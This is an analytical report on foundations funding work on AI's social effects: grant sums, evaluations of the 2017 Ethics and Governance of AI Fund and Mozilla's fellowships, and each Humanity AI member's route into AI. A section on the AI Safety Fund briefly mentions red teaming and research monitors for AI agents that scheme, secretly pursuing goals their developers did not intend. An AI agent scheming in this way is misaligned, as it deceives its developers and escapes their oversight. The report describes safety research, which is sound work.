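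Omidyar Network describes its aims in more detail than its results. It tracks whether the conditions for change are in place, such as active networks and properly funded leaders, and sees its own work as one contribution among many. That is a fair description of how policy changes, but it makes failure hard to recognise. There is much better evidence on the results of a fund it helped start in 2017.

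### The Ethics and Governance of AI fund

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund was an early joint effort by several donors to fund work on AI's social effects. It started in January 2017, with the Miami Foundation as fiscal sponsor. Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first grants that July. It named itself as a founder alongside the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta, and gave the initial sum as $27 million.

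The later evaluation, by Etulain, Barry and Horváth for the research firm Caribou Digital, has a slightly different list, totaling $26 million: $10 million each from Hoffman and Luminate, $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. It omits Pallotta, whose share may account for the missing $1 million.

Luminate replaced Omidyar Network on the list because of a reorganisation. Luminate, a separate philanthropy, grew out of Omidyar Network's initiative on governance and citizen engagement in 2018, according to its *Alumni* page. Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network* reported that Luminate became independent to be more agile. The $10 million commitment most likely moved to Luminate with the initiative's team. Both organisations belong to the Omidyar Group, the organisations through which Pierre and Pam Omidyar give and invest, so the money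 had the same ultimate source.

The fund awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. Most of the money went to the two university centres that ran the fund, with $8.3 million going to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and $6.2 million to the MIT Media Lab. The fund's director and the two centres found most of the other grantees through their own contacts, because the founders wanted quick decisions without a formal process.

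| How the fund chose grantees | Awards | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants to the Harvard and MIT centres | 5 | $14.5 million | 62% |
| Grants through the organisers' networks | 29 | $8.1 million | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |

Humanity AI has set aside a far larger share of its first pooled money, more than half, for an open call. But two of its grantees, AI Now and Data & Society, were also in the 2017 fund's first round and eventually received $662,000 and $200,000 from that fund.

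For the evaluation, Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents and held 30 interviews, 25 of them with grantees. They also surveyed 37 grantees, but only eight responded. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people whose work the fund had paid for, through either interviews or their reports to the fund.

On that evidence, 14 grantees had informed policymakers or companies, and ten, about one in four, linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. Seven grantees, which had received 6 percent of the money, reported no impact beyond outputs such as papers and prototypes. Academic influence was also uneven. In a random sample of 45 papers, about a third had at least 100 citations and almost as many had five or fewer.

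The ten cases vary widely in strength. In one of the strongest, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute studied how to test automated systems for discrimination. Amazon adopted their work in a tool for its cloud customers and published an article crediting them, so there is evidence beyond the grantee's own account. In Massachusetts, the American Civil Liberties Union used its grant to hire a policy lawyer for a campaign that contributed to eight local bans on government use of face surveillance. The bans are on public record, although other people also campaigned for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped win a New York City law that requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology.

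These three organisations received a total of $1.1 million, less than 5 percent of the fund's spending. Their results count against the decision to concentrate so much of the money in two places, especially as the evaluators found no sustained collaboration between the two. This does not prove that advocacy and applied research were a better use of money than the university centres, since a new law is easier to trace than the influence of a course or a conference. The centres also had successes, and the fund helped a small workshop on fairness in machine learning grow into a major academic conference.

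The testimony could also understate the fund's effects, because technology companies rarely reveal whose advice they have followed and some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements. The fund could have answered more of these questions if it had decided at the start what to measure. It had no explicit account of how its grants would lead to change, so Etulain and colleagues had to reconstruct one when the money was almost spent.

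They advised future funders to seek a wider range of institutions and countries, if necessary by capping the number of grants to one type of organisation. They also advised funders to define the community they want to build, which this fund never did, and to agree on measures of success before the work begins, then review the results every three or six months.

### Mozilla's fellowships and public projects

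Mozilla Foundation received a $250,000 grant from the fund and reported on the work of its fellows, who studied disinformation and AI's role in spreading it. One fellow, Camille François, testified before a US House committee. Mozilla also credited its fellows with contributing to changes at large platforms, including Pinterest's removal of anti-vaccination links and Twitter's ban on political advertisements. It acknowledged that direct attribution was difficult. These claims are much weaker than the Oxford example because the companies were under pressure from many sides.

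Mozilla both raises money from other funders and makes grants. The Omidyars finance both halves of their organisation, whereas Mozilla Foundation also gets income from its companies. One of these companies, Mozilla.ai, works on AI products, and another, Mozilla Ventures, invests in start-ups. Their spending is business investment and should not count towards the foundation's grants.

In its charitable work, Mozilla has both given awards to individuals and run its own projects. When it joined the 2023 pledge, Mozilla (2023) named three projects it would continue but did not give their budgets. The Responsible Computing Challenge trains students to consider the ethics of the technology they build. Common Voice collects recordings from volunteers so that developers can build speech technology for more kinds of speakers. The Open Source Audit Tooling Project supports tools for examining algorithms,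 a subject that MacArthur has since made central to its strategy.

All three put into practice what Mozilla calls trustworthy AI. Common Voice, for example, gives small developers data they would otherwise have to buy or collect. Audit tools help outsiders check a system without relying on the company that made it. Mozilla builds some of these public alternatives itself, while Omidyar Network mostly funds others to develop or argue for them.

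The fellowships began in 2014 and later became part of a wider fellowships and awards programme. Mozilla commissioned Superbloom, a design organisation, to evaluate five years of it. The evaluators ran three surveys and 47 interviews with current and former recipients, funders, Mozilla staff and others. Superbloom already had ties to Mozilla. The two had worked together, including on YouTube Regrets, Mozilla's research into the videos that YouTube recommends, and Superbloom's director had mentored a Mozilla fellow.

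Superbloom found that the programme had launched many careers, both for technologists who wanted to work for charities and for people in charities who wanted to work on digital rights. Recipients counted the contacts they made with one another and with Mozilla's staff among the main benefits. But few funders offered them further support when the award ended. Superbloom advised Mozilla to invest in a lasting network of former recipients and to trace its influence through that network. Like Etulain and colleagues, it concluded that funders must plan for measurement from the start.

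The two evaluations differ on whether the people these programmes train should move to technology companies. Etulain and colleagues noted that some of the 2017 fund's researchers had moved to companies such as Google and Facebook, and thought this fitted the fund's goals because it put people who knew about ethics inside the industry. Superbloom was more concerned about losing them, since companies recruit more heavily than charities and pay better. The success of such a move depends on how much influence the person has in the new job, which neither evaluation measured.

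## Packard, Kapor, Siegel, Mellon, Lumina and Doris Duke

The other six members vary widely in how long they have worked on technology. Kapor and Siegel focus mainly on it. Packard came to AI through its work on democracy and, unusually for this coalition, has also supported research into the dangers of the most capable models. Mellon, Lumina and Doris Duke are better known for funding culture and education.

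### Packard's work on democracy

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is nearly as large as MacArthur. Its 2024 tax return shows $8.5 billion in assets and about $350 million in grants paid that year, for causes such as conservation, science, reproductive rights and families in California. AI falls mainly under its Democracy, Rights, and Governance initiative.

Packard was working on AI well before it joined Humanity AI. It signed the 2023 pledge and began funding Data & Society the same year. The Packard Foundation's *Democracy Rights and Governance Initiative Overview* (2024) lists reducing the risks of AI and other new technologies as part of preparing US democracy for a rapidly changing world. The foundation's *Democracy, Rights, and Governance Initiative* (2026) specifies research, policy and safeguards as the means.

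The individual grants are small. In 2025 Packard gave the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, $200,000 to map AI's benefits and risks for democracy. That is less than a tenth of the $2.6 million listed in the Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, most of which supports Carnegie's work on other subjects. In January 2026 Carnegie published *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), a paper on how new AI technologies are becoming entangled with a crisis in democracy. The paper probably came from the grant, since it closely fits the grant's purpose. Packard also made a $200,000 grant for training democracy groups and their funders to use AI tools.

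### The AI Safety Fund

Packard also helped fund the AI Safety Fund, a project led by the AI industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023, shortly before the London pledge, through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body for safe development of the most capable models. The fund was announced with more than $10 million for outside research on the risks of those models. The first money came from the companies and four philanthropic donors: Packard, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn.

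According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Packard intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money. It seems to have followed through, since the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* now lists it among the donors that have supported the fund. Neither announcement gives the amount.

The fund pays researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups to develop ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. One is red teaming, in which testers probe a system for harmful behaviour. For the first round, in April 2024, the fund's administrators chose researchers they had invited to apply, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. They later opened calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*,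 from December 2025, names 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. The projects received over $5 million in total, so the average grant was close to the $500,000 that Humanity AI gave most of its first grantees.

Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The monitors are "black box", meaning they work without access to the model's internals. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people perform cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. None of Humanity AI's first pooled grants funded technical research of this kind.

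The fund has weaknesses as a source of independent testing. In 2024 it accepted only research on deployed models, so grantees could not use the money to examine a model before release. About a year passed between the later calls and the announcement of the 11 projects, a long time when developers release new models every few months.

The fund's management is a bigger concern. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the companies' industry body now oversees grants for testing their models. Sears and Castleberry at MacArthur want outsiders to develop such tests because they doubt companies will maintain them. The researchers may still work independently, but they depend on money that the companies partly supplied and their representatives now manage. The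 Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrower projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

Packard's second link to AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from around the world discuss how to reduce the risks of AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The first grant came from Packard's special initiatives and the second from its democracy programme, so Packard now treats at least some AI safety work as part of protecting democracy.

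The Carnegie grant, the training grant and the two grants for the dialogues total $850,000, less than 0.25 percent of what Packard paid out in 2024 alone. This sum excludes Packard's support for the AI Safety Fund and Data & Society, but AI is probably still a small part of its giving.

### Packard's forty interviews

Packard also commissioned interviews with 40 funders, researchers, advocates and policy experts in the summer and autumn of 2025 to work out what funders should do next. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) summarised them in *AI and Democracy* the following March. The interviewees included staff from six other Humanity AI members (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Siegel) and from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. Beth Goldberg, who now directs Humanity AI, was interviewed while still at Google's Jigsaw.

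The interviewees mostly thought that AI speeds up changes already under way in politics and the economy. Shevin and colleagues therefore suggest that where AI worsens an old problem, such as discrimination or monopoly, governments may only need to enforce existing civil rights and antitrust laws more strictly. Where it makes something new possible, such as large-scale persuasion by autonomous systems, governments may need new forms of oversight.

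The interviewees strongly agreed on privacy protection, transparency about how companies build and use AI, and a right to appeal automated decisions. They disagreed about further rules, including liability for developers, antitrust measures and "kill switches". Most preferred federal legislation to state laws but thought it unlikely for now.

They advised philanthropies to pay for independent measurement. Many pointed out that companies supply most of the data on how AI affects jobs, so outsiders cannot easily check claims about displacement. They also wanted funders concerned with present harms and those concerned with longer-term risks to cooperate on solutions both support, even if they disagree about which harms matter most. Packard could already do this because it funds both kinds of work.

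The advice comes from a fairly narrow group. Shevin and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no venture capitalists or "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, and few people aligned with the current federal administration. Some interviewees also had an interest in philanthropy investing more in their field. They included leaders or staff of Data & Society, DAIR and Partnership on AI, all of which later received money from Humanity AI's pool. Still, the interviews gave funders a shared overview of the field, including an appendix on more than 130 organisations, according to Packard Foundation's *AI and Democracy*.

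In November 2026, Packard appointed Kelly Born, one of the three authors, as its senior adviser on AI, according to the Packard Foundation's *Insights*. The appointment suggests that Packard is starting to treat AI as a subject in its own right.

### Kapor and fairness in technology

The Kapor Foundation wants people long excluded from the technology industry to have a fair chance of working in it, and it funds groups that challenge the harm technology does to them. Its chief executive, Allison Scott, is an education researcher who co-wrote the 2017 Tech Leavers Study, which examined why people quit jobs in the industry. According to YesPress' *Allison Scott and the talent tech keeps losing* (2026), Scott's work ranges from first computer science classes to the workplace, investment and the rules for AI. On this view, teaching more children to code does little good if the companies that later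 hire them treat them badly.

Kapor runs its policy work through its Equitable Technology Policy Initiative, which supports advocacy and research centred on racial justice. When the foundation joined the 2023 pledge, it named 18 partners in this work but did not state any amounts. They included research groups such as DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the NAACP, Color of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, whose work on discrimination extends far beyond technology. Kapor can therefore bring AI to the attention of civil rights organisations that already have members, lawyers and experience of campaigning.

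Two of the 18 partners, DAIR and TechEquity, later received pooled grants from Humanity AI. A third, the Center on Race & Digital Justice, probably did too, under the name Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. Kapor did not specify which of its partners had received grants, so the overlap shows earlier contact but not how much money was involved. Kapor also has not published its share of the $25 million it committed jointly with Omidyar Network in 2024.

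In September 2026, after joining Humanity AI, Kapor updated its guide to responsible AI for schools. The guide combines Kapor's interests in computing education and technology policy, and it fits the initiative's education area better than most of Kapor's earlier policy work. Unlike a grant to an advocacy group, a guide can reach teachers directly, though its value depends on how many schools use it and whether it changes what they do.

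### Siegel and public interest technology

Siegel Family Endowment sees technology as a kind of infrastructure, which a fair society needs as much as it needs roads or schools. Its work on public interest technology is part of that programme. Siegel Family Endowment's *Introducing our Public Interest Technology Case Studies* presents six of its grantees, and four of them train people for public service or place them in it:

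- TechCongress recruits technologists early or midway in their careers for fellowships in congressional offices;
- Govern For America places young people in public sector jobs around the country;
- build4good, run by New America, matches students with nonprofits for paid summer internships;
- the Public Interest Technology University Network, which Ford also supports, offers its members seed funding to test new approaches.

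TechCongress has the most direct connection to AI policy. Its fellows give congressional offices their own technical expertise as Congress considers rules on generative AI, social media and privacy. Siegel's reasoning is close to Ford's, but Ford has concentrated on placing technologists in civil rights groups, while TechCongress places them in Congress. The case study explains the programme's purpose but does not show whether offices with fellows wrote better laws, which would be hard to measure.

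The fifth grantee is the #BlackTechFutures Research Institute at Stillman College, a historically Black college. It connects researchers who study Black technology businesses and workers in their own cities. The sixth is Mozilla's Data Futures Lab, which from 2021 to 2024 funded and advised projects that aimed to give people more control over their data. Mozilla has since closed it as a separate initiative. Siegel, which funded the lab and so is not a neutral judge, says this happened because the lab succeeded and Mozilla adopted its approach more widely.

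The lab is also an example of members funding one another before Humanity AI. If Siegel gave Mozilla an aligned grant and Mozilla used the money for aligned grants of its own, the members would have to avoid counting the money twice toward the $500 million pledge.

Siegel does not give amounts for the six case studies. Its longest traceable AI funding is for Data & Society, which lists it as a funder from 2017, with several renewals. The latest support runs from 2024 to 2026, so Siegel was probably still funding Data & Society separately when the pool chose the institute to lead AI Civics.

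### Mellon, Lumina and Doris Duke

Mellon is the largest US funder of the arts and humanities, which it has supported since 1969. Before Humanity AI, it had funded at least one technology research institute, Data & Society, from 2023 to 2025. The institute's list of funders doesn't include the amount or purpose.

Since joining, Mellon has treated AI partly as a matter for universities. Maria Sachiko Cecire, a programme officer for higher learning, was its spokesperson on the first pooled grants. She said the humanities should help ensure that choices about AI reflect society's deepest values. Two of the recipients, Kinfolk Tech and the Digital Public Library of America, are especially close to Mellon's field. Mellon illustrated its announcement with a photograph of Kinfolk that it had commissioned, so the two may have worked together earlier, though this doesn't show that Mellon had given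 Kinfolk a grant.

Artists may find the coalition's position on AI too accommodating. In Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), the members call AI "an enhancer" of human creativity but acknowledge that artists are asking how their contributions will be valued and whether the law will protect their work. For an illustrator whose clients have switched to generated images, AI is a competitor. Stronger ownership rights, which the members support, could get artists paid when companies train models on their work but would not necessarily bring back lost commissions.

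Lumina funds education and credentials after high school. Of the first pooled grants, the one to Student Defense is closest to Lumina's field, and the project it funds will focus on colleges with few resources. Lumina's interest in credentials also connects the initiative's education and labor areas. If AI changes which skills employers pay for, colleges will have to change what they teach, and students will need to know which qualifications are still worth the cost.

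*Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy* (Cummings, 2026) lists the arts, child well-being and conservation as areas Doris Duke funds. The arts are its most obvious connection to Humanity AI. Performers have particular reason to worry about AI, because a company can use it to copy their voices or bodies as well as their finished work.

The joint announcements mention no AI or technology grants by Lumina or Doris Duke from before October 2025. But they do not describe each member's past grants in full, so both foundations may have made some.

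### Two routes to AI

Three things help to show which of the six foundations were already part of the network of technology policy funders: who signed the 2023 pledge, who funded Data & Society, and whose staff took part in Packard's interviews.

| Foundation | Signed the 2023 pledge | Funded Data & Society by 2024 | Took part in the 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard | Yes | Yes, from 2023 | Commissioned them |
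| Kapor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Siegel | No | Yes, from 2017 | Yes |
| Mellon | No | Yes, from 2023 | No |
| Lumina | No | No | No |
| Doris Duke | No | No | No |

Packard, Kapor and Siegel were clearly part of that network. They also have strengths that MacArthur and Ford have less of: Packard has contacts in AI safety, Kapor works with teachers as well as civil rights groups, and Siegel has experience placing technologists in government. But their earlier grantees overlap with those of the other members, so they may direct the pooled money back to organisations the members already know.

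Mellon, Lumina and Doris Duke appear to have come to AI mainly through culture and education, although Mellon is a partial exception because it has supported Data & Society. They know libraries, colleges and arts organisations that are affected by AI but do not specialise in it. This should be particularly useful for finding the newcomers the funders hope to reach through the open call. The three may be less able to judge the technical side of a proposal, such as a plan to build a dataset or audit a model, but could rely on Mozilla or Siegel for that.
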